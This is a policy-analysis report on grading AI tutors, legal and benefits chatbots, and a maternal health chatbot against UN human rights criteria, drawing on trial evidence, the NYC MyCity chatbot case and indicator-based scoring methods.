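Northcutt and colleagues also checked the transcripts for six teaching behaviours. A tutor got credit for a behaviour if it appeared once in a session, so longer and wordier sessions tended to score higher. An assessor should check the quality of practice questions separately, by having a teacher work through a sample. With GPT-5.4 mini, students disputed the supplied answer to about 11 percent of the mathematics problems they attempted, though some of those objections may have been wrong.

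Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half could use AI. Those students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on an unaided test the same day and 0.21 SD higher on a second test a week later, though the later result was not quite statistically significant. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the same-day gain, but nobody broke them on the second.

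How students used AI seemed to matter. A week later, those who had asked it for explanations scored 0.24 SD above the group without AI, while those who had let it write the essay scored 0.24 SD below. The second figure is very uncertain because the students chose how to use AI and only 9 percent of users relied on it purely to do the work.

A trial closer to ordinary schoolwork tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams taken in England at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 2.56 marks, or 0.33 SD, over ordinary revision. But 30.7 percent of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the ordinary revision group than the Medly group. The trial understates Medly's benefit if the weakest pupils left the ordinary revision group, and overstates it if the strongest did.

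### How much of the evidence is independent

Shaheed's observation in 2024 that most claimed evidence came from developers was a fair warning. Newer work answers part of it.

| Trial | Who ran it | Learners | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Mainly university researchers | High-school pupils | Exam after AI access ended |
| De Simone and colleagues | World Bank | Secondary pupils | End of the programme |
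| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Google and Eedi | Secondary pupils | Problems on the next topic |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Google and Fab AI | Junior secondary pupils | End of the programme |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Handshake AI | Mostly students aged 18 to 23 | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Middlebury College researchers | Undergraduates | One week later |

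The World Bank did not make Copilot, and according to its reproducibility record, the published results could be recreated from the data. That rules out some calculation errors, but not weaknesses in the design. Handshake AI tested models from several other companies, but it built the tutoring platform itself. The Medly trial's self-description as "practitioner-led" does not establish whether the people who ran it were independent of the company.

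A developer's trial can still be good evidence if others control the important steps. In Sierra Leone, Google hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Google and Fab AI also published their analysis plan beforehand. But outsiders cannot easily check the result, because the AEA RCT Registry, which records economists' trials, lists the data as unavailable.

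Pooling studies reduces dependence on any one developer. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized trials that compared AI with no AI and tested students without assistance. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Individual results ranged from the harm in Türkiye to a gain of 0.86 SD for engineering students who followed a structured prompting method. An average gain therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular tutor helps.

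The evidence is weakest for primary education, because only five of the 14 trials involved schoolchildren and none included children under 10. The trials described here also lasted from less than an hour to about two months, while a pupil may use a tutor for years. Shaheed expects studies of long-term effects to take years, and notes that the first comprehensive studies of smartphones and children's well-being appeared only in 2024, about a decade after the phones became common.

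An assessor should ask for a trial of the tutor itself, with pupils like those who will use it. The trial should include an unaided test and another test some months later. Records of practice marks or user satisfaction are not a substitute for such a trial.

### Personalized but not adapted

Many companies call their tutors personalized, meaning that the tutors adjust the pace and difficulty to each pupil. Adaptability also covers the pupil's language, disability and community, and changes in society.

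An AI tutor's personalized lessons can leave a pupil worse off. Suppose a girl who speaks Quechua at home gets word problems in Spanish. She misreads several, so the tutor keeps lowering the difficulty until she is adding whole numbers, although she can solve equations. The tutor has treated a language problem as a lack of mathematical skill. An assessor can check for this error by giving the pupil the same problem in Quechua, in Spanish and in symbols alone.

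Keeping her on easier work would also conflict with the Committee's view that access to secondary education does not depend on a student's "apparent capacity or ability". The Committee was writing about school places, so its view applies to a tutor's difficulty settings only by analogy. A tutor may start her on easier work, but it should regularly give her a chance to move up.

AI tutors can make similar mistakes with disabled pupils. A tutor that treats slow replies as a sign of confusion will misjudge a boy who types with one finger because of cerebral palsy. Letting him speak or turning off the timer might fix this. But schools can also use adapted software as an excuse to separate pupils. Shaheed warns that relying on AI for disabled students can be "dangerously segregationist", as it would be if a school sent the boy to work alone with a tablet while his classmates learned together.

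Community affects when pupils can learn as well as what they understand. In a farming district, many pupils may miss three weeks of school at harvest time. A personalized tutor might resume where each pupil stopped, but the class may have moved on. An adaptable service would let the teacher change the order of lessons, provide offline work and use local examples.

The trial in Sierra Leone shows why an assessor should report results by group. The average improved, but pupils who started with weaker mathematics, and most needed help, gained much less than stronger pupils. If the relationship between starting level and gain was a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started equally far below gained only about 0.06 SD. Teachers also said that some pupils struggled with reading or with the technology.

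Some of the adaptation in that trial came from the teachers, who designed the lessons and changed activities as pupils' needs changed. An assessor should therefore grade the tutor together with the teachers who use it, and check whether the teachers have the time and software settings to make such changes.

### Schooling as a social good

Even an excellent AI tutor leaves out part of what the Covenant means by education. Children cannot learn to take part in a free society only by solving problems with a machine, which supports Shaheed's view that digital education should not replace schools. The OECD also cautions that AI may lack a person's social impact even when it does a task, such as giving feedback, equally well.

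The trials do not refute this objection, because their main results are scores in subjects such as mathematics, English and science. A tutor could raise those scores while pupils spent less time together. But pupils can also use AI together, as in Sierra Leone, where they shared devices and discussed the lesson as a class. An assessor should therefore record whether a service adds to children's time with each other or replaces it.

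The objection is weaker for a child who has no school place. A refugee girl whose camp has no secondary school does not lose a classroom by using an AI tutor. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights encourages "alternative" programmes alongside regular secondary schools and wants education to be delivered in varied ways. It also recognises a right to fundamental education for everyone, of any age, whose basic learning needs are unmet. A woman of 40 who never finished primary school has that right, and lessons on her phone may fit around her work better than a classroom.

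A State that offers an AI tutor still has a duty to provide schools. The trials give little evidence of how much children without a school would gain from a tutor, because the pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone already attended school and had teachers to guide them. A child without a school may be unable to read the tutor's messages. Before a ministry relies on a tutor for these children, it should test the tutor with them, provide an adult who can help, and arrange regular meetings with other learners nearby.

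## Checking legal and benefits advice, where the criteria must be borrowed

People also ask chatbots how to stop an eviction or appeal against the loss of a benefit. Neither General Comment 13 nor General Comment 14 covers such advice. An assessor who applies the four-part test to a legal chatbot therefore extends it twice, from States to a service and from health to law.

The best justification for borrowing the criteria is that people often need advice to obtain other rights in the Covenant. A woman who misses an appeal deadline may lose a benefit she is legally entitled to. The Committee has also used similar criteria for several rights, so applying them to a new subject fits its practice.

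Law differs from medicine in ways that weaken the analogy. Tenants on two sides of a border may have opposite rights. Legal advice also usually concerns a dispute, in which a landlord can take advantage of a tenant's mistake.

### The nearest texts

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 18* (2006) interprets the right to work. Under availability, States must have specialized services that help people identify and find jobs. Accessibility includes the right to seek, obtain and impart information on how to get work. Both passages suit an AI assistant that a State employment service offers to jobseekers. The heading "acceptability and quality" is less useful because it concerns the job itself, including safe conditions and the right to join a trade union.

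General Comment 19, which the same Committee adopted in 2007, interprets the right to social security. People have a right to seek, receive and impart information on all their entitlements "in a clear and transparent manner". A State that wants to withdraw a benefit must provide reasonable notice, a way to challenge the decision and legal help to do so. But its list of elements describes the benefit scheme, not advice about it. "Adequacy", for example, means that payments are large enough and last long enough.

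The closest text is *General recommendation No. 33 on women's access to justice* (2015), from the CEDAW Committee, the expert body that monitors the UN convention on discrimination against women. It names six components of access to justice: justiciability (being able to claim rights as legal entitlements), availability, accessibility, good quality, remedies for victims and accountability. The UN human rights office repeated the list in a December paper (OHCHR, 2025). The Committee also wants legal aid providers to be competent, respect confidentiality and have enough time to defend their clients.

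General Recommendation 33 concerns women and is mostly about courts and similar bodies, so using it to grade a chatbot that advises everyone is another extension by analogy.

An assessor can keep the four-part test as the overall structure because it covers quality and confidentiality separately. The detailed criteria can come from General Comment 19 and General Recommendation 33. Remedies and accountability then need their own entries.

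### Turning quality into checks

"Scientifically and medically appropriate" has no direct legal equivalent. These five checks come closest.

| Check | What to try | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Right jurisdiction | Ask about a rent increase without naming a place | The chatbot asks where the user lives before it states a rule |
| Law in force on the date | Ask about events before and after a recent change in the law | It applies the correct version to each |
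| Real citations | Look up every law and case it cites | Each one exists, is still valid and supports the claim |
| Deadlines | Give the dates of a letter and its arrival | It works out the last day correctly and shows how |
| Referral | Describe a court hearing next week | It names a service that can represent the user in time |

An older version of a law can still apply after the law changes. If a country limits rent deposits from July, a tenant who paid hers in May may still come under the old rule. A chatbot that always applies the latest version could give her the wrong answer.

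Citations need three separate checks because a real case can still be irrelevant. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Anyone who looked up those cases would have found the problem. Noticing that a real judgment does not support the claim takes more skill than most tenants have.

### A benefit appeal through all four criteria

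In this invented example, people must appeal within 30 days of the date on the decision letter. Until January, they had 60 days. In the neighbouring region, the 30 days begin when the letter arrives.

A woman's disability benefit stops. The letter notifying her is dated 2 March and arrives on 9 March. On 3 April, she asks a chatbot whether she can still appeal.

| Rule the chatbot applies | Deadline it gives | Effect on the user |
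|---|---|---|
| Current local law | 1 April | She knows she is two days late |
| The neighbouring region's law | 8 April | She thinks she has five days left |
| The law before January | 1 May | She thinks she has four weeks left |

Only the first answer can pass on **quality**. It should also tell her to appeal that day and to ask the tribunal to accept the appeal late, if local law allows it.

For **availability**, the assessor checks whether the service covers benefits law in the user's region and works on the day she needs it. The user may also need someone to represent her, so the assessor should call the legal aid office that the chatbot recommends and ask when it could take her case.

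**Accessibility** covers whether she can use the service on her phone, in her language and at a price she can pay. Telling her to hire a lawyer she cannot afford would fail on economic accessibility. Telling her only that "deadlines vary" would fail on information accessibility, because she needs to know her own deadline.

Confidentiality is harder to secure than in health care, because the benefits office may run the chatbot. If a claimant mentions that she worked a few hours last month, the office could use this against her. A separate company's chatbot would not necessarily be safer. In February 2026, a US federal judge ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude. A chatbot should warn claimants before they describe anything that could harm their case.

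For **acceptability**, lawyers' professional ethics can take the place of medical ethics. Lawyers must be loyal to their clients and let them decide whether to appeal. If the benefits office instructs its chatbot to discourage appeals, the chatbot fails on acceptability, even if it answers politely. The assessor can test for this by asking about a strong case and a weak one. The chatbot should explain the prospects of each and leave the decision to the user.

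### When the advice proves wrong

Suppose the chatbot told her that she had until 1 May to appeal. She appeals on 20 April, and the tribunal rejects the appeal because it is 19 days late. Grading the chatbot's advice against the four criteria identifies the error but does not reinstate her appeal.

Under General Recommendation 33, remedies should be prompt, effective and proportionate to the harm. They can include compensation and restitution, which restores what the person lost. For this woman, restitution would mean treating the appeal as two days late, as it was when she asked. Compensation might cover the debts she ran up while she was without the benefit.

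A private company whose chatbot gave the wrong advice could pay compensation but could not reopen the appeal, so a full remedy may depend on the State. The assessor should ask whether the tribunal accepts wrong advice from a chatbot as a reason for a late appeal, and whether users can save a dated copy of the conversation as proof.

To ensure accountability, the CEDAW Committee recommends independent monitoring, a body that receives complaints about people who work in the justice system, and data on the number and nature of cases. For a chatbot, someone independent should be able to find out how many users received the old deadline and make the deployer correct it and warn those users.

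The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also calls for remedies when a State violates the right to social security, but it doesn't include them in its list of the right's elements. An assessor who filled in only the four headings could easily leave remedies out.

National law sometimes already provides a remedy. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether a benefits office would also have to pay depends on the country's law on claims against public bodies.

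### What tests of legal AI have found

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Stanford researchers led by Varun Magesh put more than 200 questions about US law to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools search a legal database before they answer, but they still gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, 17 to 33 percent of the time. The tests took place in 2024, so the rates do not describe current products.

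Newer results look better. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported overall scores of 74 to 78 percent for ChatGPT and three legal products on US legal research questions, compared with 69 percent for lawyers. But the test used lawyers' questions. A tenant may leave out the date on a notice or not know which kind of tenancy she has, just as users of health chatbots left out symptoms in the trial by Bean and colleagues. A fair test of public legal advice would need ordinary people as users.

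Legal aid bodies have mostly tried AI as a tool for their staff. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave US legal aid workers access to AI tools, and about 90 percent reported being more productive. That result reflects the workers' own impressions and doesn't show whether clients got better advice.

Citizens Advice, a British charity, tested an assistant called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. A supervisor checks each draft before the adviser uses it. The UK government reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of the drafts needed no changes. As with the supervised AI tutors, this result is weak evidence that a chatbot would do well without a supervisor.

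### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to explain city rules to business owners. The Markup's *NYC’s AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants who receive rental assistance. City law forbids this, except in small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. When Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC then tested the chatbot, it told her that locking out a tenant was legal and that rents had no upper limit.

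New York City's chatbot also made mistakes about business rules, its main subject. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it failed to give the correct minimum wage, said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and said shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned that in 2020.

Officials knew that a public service could do this kind of damage. At a panel, the city's commissioner for small businesses had said of Air Canada's chatbot, "That can’t happen to government", The Markup reports in *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024). Yet the city left its own chatbot online after the errors became public (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the*).

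The city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and told users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. The disclaimer undermined the purpose of the service, since business owners used it to find out what the law required. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office that January, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

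On the four-part test, the chatbot did well on price and could answer at any hour, but it failed badly on quality. Removing it about 22 months after the first report stopped new errors but did not compensate a worker whose employer had taken her tips on the chatbot's advice.

Much of the pressure for change came from outside the service. Journalists found the errors, and a member of the new mayor's transition team who saw their reports suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the wider MyCity project, which had cost $100 million, was poorly managed. A new city office was supposed to assess agencies' algorithms and set up a process for public complaints by June 2026. In July, there was no sign that it existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started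 to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

In October 2026, the city proposed a rule for private companies' chatbots, which Sundaram (2026) describes in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Businesses would have to disclose automated customer service, let customers talk to a person instead, and ensure their systems avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers. A public benefits chatbot would probably fall outside the rule, but an assessor could still use the same requirements to check it.

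### Who may give legal advice

Many places reserve some or all legal advice for licensed lawyers. In the United States, each state sets its own rules. Anyone can usually give general information ("tenants can contest an eviction"), but applying the law to a person's situation ("you must reply by Friday") may count as practising law. The woman with the benefit appeal needs the law applied to her situation.

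Supporters of licensing point out that clients often cannot recognise bad advice until they have lost their case. A lawyer has passed exams, owes duties to the client and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. A chatbot offers none of these protections, and because it sounds confident, a client can miss an error that leads to the loss of their home.

Critics reply that most people who need legal help never reach a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, the alternative to AI advice is often a web search or no help. Critics also suspect that licensing rules protect lawyers' incomes as well as the public.

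The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on whether people without a lawyer do better with imperfect advice than with none. The answer may differ by task, since a chatbot can do much less harm by explaining an official form than by telling a tenant to stop paying rent.

General Recommendation 33 supports a middle position, in which non-lawyers may provide legal help but are expected to be competent and protect confidentiality. In it, the CEDAW Committee recommends training paralegals, who assist with legal work without being lawyers, and forming partnerships with competent non-governmental providers. By analogy, a State could permit AI advice on limited subjects if the deployer publishes its error rates and offers a remedy.

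US courts have not settled the matter. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wants to train volunteers who are not lawyers to advise New Yorkers sued over debts. A federal judge allowed this in 2022 on free speech grounds. In September 2025, an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back because the judge had applied too strict a test to the licensing rules. The courts' reasoning could also matter for chatbots.

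In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The insurer says it had to pay to respond to her many court filings. The lawsuit concerns harm to the opposing party, which the four-part test does not consider.

Regulators can also act against false advertising without deciding who may practise law. In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had sold its service as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The order required the company to pay $193,000.

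### What AI companies' rules allow

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The wording best fits a business that advises clients. A legal aid office whose lawyers check every answer could comply. Selling unchecked eviction advice would probably violate the policy.

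The rule did not stop ChatGPT from discussing users' legal problems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied changing how the chatbot handled such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the revision as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for wrong answers. The revision may protect the company, but it doesn't improve the advice or give users a remedy when the advice is wrong.

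OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, law and essential government services. A benefits office could therefore use the model to explain an appeal, but not to reject one without human review.

OpenAI revised its policies again in 2026. Its summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, lists clarified requirements for high-stakes uses among the changes. An assessor should check the version in force on the day of the test.

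A separate OpenAI document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" among the 2025 version's guidelines. The guideline is set at "developer level", OpenAI's term for instructions that a business building on the model can change. Two legal chatbots that use the same model may therefore answer differently if only one deployer has kept the default. The assessor should ask both about the benefit appeal and record whether each gives the woman her deadline.

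## Turning the findings into a grade

Checking a service against every criterion produces different kinds of findings, such as a data price, an error rate and a language the chatbot writes badly. To turn them into a grade, the assessor has to choose what to measure, decide what level is good enough and combine the results. Human rights monitors have methods for the first two steps. General Comment 14 gives no formula for combining the results, so the assessor has to choose one and justify it.

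### Indicators and benchmarks

An indicator is what an assessor measures, and a benchmark is the level the indicator must reach. If the indicator is the share of messages that get an answer, the benchmark might be 99 percent.

In paragraphs 57 and 58 of General Comment 14, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls on States to identify indicators, break down the results by the prohibited grounds of discrimination and set national benchmarks. The Committee and the State then jointly consider the indicators and benchmarks, a step the Committee calls "scoping". The State uses the benchmarks for the next five years, and then both review whether it met them and what got in the way. In the Committee's view, a State that fails to monitor the right to health violates its duty to fulfil it. This process concerns a country's health system, so applying it to a single chatbot is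 an analogy, even when a ministry runs the chatbot.

The UN human rights office sorts indicators into three kinds. In OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2011), structural indicators cover a State's commitments, process indicators cover its efforts to meet them, and outcome indicators cover the results for people. For a ministry's maternal health chatbot, they might be:

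| Criterion | Structural | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The contract requires notice before a model is withdrawn | Share of test messages that get an answer | Share of women who got an answer when they needed one |
| Accessibility | The ministry has promised a version in every local language | Number of languages that native speakers have tested | Share of women in each group who can use it |
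| Acceptability | A published rule limits who may read messages | Share of staff trained in that rule | Share of women willing to describe their symptoms |
| Quality | Midwives must approve each new model | Share of emergency test cases answered safely | Share of users who take the correct action |

Each of the three kinds is a check on the others. A promised translation does little good if nobody commissions it, and women may take the correct action for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

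The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, has published tools for measuring the four criteria, commonly abbreviated as AAAQ. One of them, *The AAAQ Framework and the Right to Water*, uses specific standards, generic indicators and generic benchmarks. For a chatbot, the standard could be that every woman understands the answers, the indicator could be the share of women in each language group who do, and the benchmark could be 90 percent. The institute's companion manual covers how to adapt the indicators to local conditions.

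In *AAAQ & Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights*, Kähler, Villumsen and colleagues (2017) apply the criteria to services that include care before and after birth, so their paper is the nearest starting point for grading a maternal health chatbot. They ask for "continuous supply" under availability and want services to be acceptable to consumers, neither of which General Comment 14 mentions. They call their indicators illustrative. Anyone may use the tools, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *The AAAQ toolbox* includes some for businesses as well as States.

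### How a panel chose indicators for breast cancer

Montel, Coleman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and monitoring the right to health in breast cancer*, show how to shorten a long list of indicators. They drew up 151 candidates, 128 of them new, and put them through a Delphi study, in which experts score proposals anonymously, see the group's scores and comments, and score again. Of the 31 experts they invited, 13 answered the first round and 10 the second. The researchers selected an indicator if at least 80 percent of the panel gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, and rejected it if at least 80 percent gave it 1 or 2.

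After two rounds, the panel had selected 54 indicators, rejected three and left 97 undecided. Its members had suggested three of the selected indicators themselves. One selected indicator is the share of patients with suspected cancer who see a consultant within two weeks of referral. Another is the share who feel they received enough understandable information to take part in decisions, broken down by wealth, ethnicity and language. An assessor could ask a chatbot's users almost the same question. The panel did not agree on indicators of patient satisfaction, perhaps because it thought them inaccurate and hard to compare.

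Montel and colleagues suggest that the four criteria may be easier to measure than other parts of the right to health, because 30 of the 54 selected indicators concern services and information. The selection rates don't support this, since the panel chose 32 percent of the 95 original candidates on those subjects and 38 percent of the other 56.

The study's method is more useful than its list of indicators. Everyone on the panel came from Europe or North America, some indicators passed with only six votes, and the researchers deliberately ignored whether data existed for the indicators. They also consider 55 indicators for one disease too many for international monitoring bodies to manage. OHCHR likewise wants indicators to be "few in number". Two or three for each criterion would probably be enough for one chatbot.

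### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose each criterion has a score between 0 and 100 percent. An assessor could take the average:

Average = (availability + accessibility + acceptability + quality) / 4

Another option is to require a minimum for every criterion:

Pass = every score is at or above its own benchmark

The last option is to follow people through the service and count how many are left at each stage. It comes from Tanahashi's *Health service coverage and its evaluation* (1978), which treats coverage as the extent of interaction between a health service and the people it is meant for, from the allocation of resources to the desired result. *A continuous quality improvement strategy to strengthen screening practices*, a study of anaemia care in Nigeria, lists his stages as availability, accessibility, acceptability, contact (people use the service) and effective coverage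 (they receive good care).

*Identifying implementation bottlenecks for maternal and newborn health interventions in rural districts*, a study in Tanzania, uses an adapted version in which each stage depends on the one before:

Coverage at a stage = people who have passed this stage and all earlier ones / everyone who needs the service

Final coverage = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here each s is the share of people at one stage who get through to the next.

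The average and the sequence can give very different impressions of the same service. *Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* reports that care during pregnancy in Bangladesh scored 75 percent for availability, 50.3 percent for accessibility, 33.5 percent for use, 13.6 percent for adequate coverage and 0 percent for effective coverage. The five figures average 34 percent, although effective coverage was zero.

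Tanahashi's model is still in use. UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank modified it in 2002, and analysts have applied their version in more than 50 countries, according to *Evaluating health service coverage in Ghana's Volta Region*. WHO's *Handbook for conducting assessments of barriers to effective coverage with health services* also builds on Tanahashi's model, according to *Towards leaving no one behind in North Macedonia*, a study that used a draft of the handbook.

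Thommesen, Kismul and colleagues (2020), in *The midwife helped me ... otherwise I could have died*, mistakenly write that Tanahashi "described the AAAQ framework" in 1978. Tanahashi proposed a way to count the people a service reaches, and quality is part of his last stage, not a separate criterion. The Committee adopted its four criteria in 2000 as requirements for States, and they cover matters that a headcount leaves out, such as confidentiality. His stages and the Committee's criteria share three words, which may explain the confusion. Later work such as *Assessing Barriers to Effective Coverage of Health Services for Adolescents* draws on both Tanahashi's model and rights-based frameworks.

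### Whether strengths can offset failures

The Committee calls the four criteria "interrelated and essential elements" of the right to health. The average fits poorly with "essential", because a clinic that is open, free and respectful but gives patients expired drugs could still score 75 percent. "Interrelated" suggests that a failure on one criterion can spread to others, as when a woman who distrusts a chatbot leaves out a symptom and may get worse advice. This favours the sequence, which counts only the women for whom every stage works.

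A defender of averages could reply by pointing to local conditions and progressive realization. A poor country may have to choose between a better model and wider coverage, and an average helps show whether the choice is a net gain.

That is a reasonable way to plan a budget, but limited resources do not turn a failure into a pass. They can justify a lower benchmark or more time to reach it. This is an interpretation, because the Committee was describing health systems and did not discuss scores.

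The sequence also allows some offsetting. If one share halves and another doubles, the final coverage stays the same, and only a zero cannot be offset. Requiring a minimum for every criterion is therefore the closest match to "essential". But scores of 5 and 59 percent both fail a benchmark of 60, so the verdict hides progress. It is best to decide the pass by the minimum, publish the scores beside it, and use the sequence to find where the service loses people.

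### A maternal health chatbot for 10,000 women

In this invented example, a ministry offers a free chatbot to 10,000 pregnant women, of whom 2,000 speak a minority language. The percentages in brackets are shares of the women left at the previous stage.

| Stage | Who still counts | All women | Minority-language women | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Every pregnant woman | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
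| Supply | The chatbot covers her district and works when she needs it | 9,000 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) | 7,200 (90%) |
| Connection | She has a phone, a signal and data she can afford | 7,200 (80%) | 1,080 (60%) | 6,120 (85%) |
| Language | She understands the answers | 6,480 (90%) | 432 (40%) | 6,048 (99%) |
| Trust | She is willing to describe her symptoms | 4,860 (75%) | 216 (50%) | 4,644 (77%) |
| Correct action | She does what a midwife would advise | 3,402 (70%) | 108 (50%) | 3,294 (71%) |

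For all women, final coverage is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 34 percent. The multiplication works only because the assessor measured each share among women who had passed the earlier stages. Multiplying shares from separate surveys of phones, languages and trust would not give the same answer.

The last stage records what women did, so it is stricter than a test of the model's answers. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that users can do much worse than the model they consult. ENN's *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child and adolescent health and nutrition* summarises an expert group's definition of effective coverage, which goes one stage further and requires a positive health outcome. The example stops at the correct action because the outcome also depends on the hospital.

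Only 5.4 percent of minority-language women reach the last stage, compared with 41 percent of other women. This gap isn't visible in the overall figure of 34 percent because minority-language women make up a fifth of the total.

The ministry can also use the table to decide what to fix first. It should look for the stage with the lowest share, which is not always the one that loses the most women. Among minority-language women, poor connection removes 720 and language removes 648, but fixing language would help more. If every connected woman understood the answers and the later shares stayed the same, the number taking the correct action would rise from 108 to 270. Connecting every woman in the districts covered would raise it only to 180.

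Now suppose a company offers a rival chatbot that has a better model but needs a newer phone and works in fewer languages. Of the 10,000 women, 9,000 live where it is available, 4,500 can connect, 3,600 understand it, 3,240 trust it and 3,078 take the correct action. Before testing, the ministry set benchmarks of 80 percent for availability, 60 for accessibility (which combines connection and language), 70 for acceptability and 90 for quality.

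| Measure | Ministry's chatbot | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 90% | 90% |
| Accessibility | 72% | 40% |
| Acceptability (trust) | 75% | 90% |
| Quality (correct action) | 70% | 95% |
| **Average** | 77% | 79% |
| **Minimum for every criterion** | Fails on quality | Fails on accessibility |
| **Sequence** | 3,402 women (34%) | 3,078 women (31%) |

Grading by the average puts the rival first, because its high scores offset the 60 percent of women in its districts who cannot use it. Grading by the sequence puts the ministry's chatbot first by 324 women, and neither service passes when graded by the minimum.

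The sequence counts successes, so it leaves out the people a service misleads. With the ministry's chatbot, 1,458 women describe their symptoms but then do not take the correct action, compared with 162 for the rival. An assessor should therefore report this number beside the final coverage.

The minimum is the most useful result for deciding what to do next. The ministry needs a better model, while the company needs to support older phones and more languages. If the ministry could put the company's model into its chatbot and 95 percent of its users (4,617 women) then took the correct action, the service would meet all four benchmarks overall. It would still fail for women who speak minority languages, whose accessibility score is 24 percent.

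None of these figures is a legal finding. OHCHR cautions that indicators do not replace an analysis of the human rights situation, and the United Nations (2006) calls the assessment of treaty compliance "essentially a qualitative and quasi-judicial exercise". The grade should come with reasons, because a score of 24 percent means something different if the ministry is still training translators than if it decided that serving the minority was not worth the expense.

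### How a grade can mislead

"Good quality" is too vague to grade against until someone decides how many missed emergencies are too many. An assessor who decides this after seeing the results can pass or fail almost any service. The remedy is to publish the benchmarks before testing and agree them with an outside body, much as the Committee does in scoping. According to OHCHR, a benchmark can rest on a norm or on evidence. A norm might be that the chatbot never tells a woman with heavy bleeding to wait, while evidence might come from how often callers to a midwives' telephone line take the correct action.

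A ministry can also do this before it commits to a chatbot. MacNaughton and Forman (2014), in *The Value of Mainstreaming Human Rights into Health Impact Assessment*, recommend using the four criteria to assess policies in advance. This takes time and data, because the ministry would first have to measure how well the midwives do. The ministry could also set low benchmarks to ensure a pass, so an outsider has to agree to them.

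An assessor can count the same fault twice, under both acceptability and quality. For example, a chatbot might tell a woman whose baby has stopped moving not to worry. The answer is medically wrong, which is a matter of quality, and it does not improve her health, which the Committee put under acceptability. If the assessor takes 20 points off both scores, the average of the four scores falls by 10 points instead of 5. Each indicator should count under one criterion only, with a note under the other. Medical correctness could go under quality, and respect and consent under acceptability. This costs little, but some choices will be arbitrary, and assessors still need the table of smallest cures to show who has to act.

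**Averages that hide groups.** The minority-language women's four scores average about 54 percent, although only 5.4 percent of the women take the correct action. Applying the minimum separately to each group keeps an average from hiding this, and the Committee already wants indicators broken down by the prohibited grounds of discrimination. Grading each group separately requires a much larger survey. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points, an assessor needs about 385 women from each group. Of 385 minority-language women, only about 42 would have trusted the chatbot with their symptoms, so the share of those 42 who take the correct action would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Breaking down results also means collecting sensitive data. OHCHR notes that people have used figures on ethnicity to perpetuate racism, so women should be free to say how they identify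 themselves, and the assessor has to protect their answers.

If developers choose the indicators, a company with a strong model and a demanding app has an incentive to measure accuracy. In the example, the rival wins by 95 to 70 if only quality counts. OHCHR wants independent, impartial and transparent bodies to produce indicators. For a chatbot, such a body could choose them with midwives and pregnant women, including some who cannot use the service, and let the company comment but not decide. This requires funding and outside access to the company's records, though the Danish tools can save some of the work. Independent bodies can still be biased, as the breast cancer panel's narrow geographic range shows.

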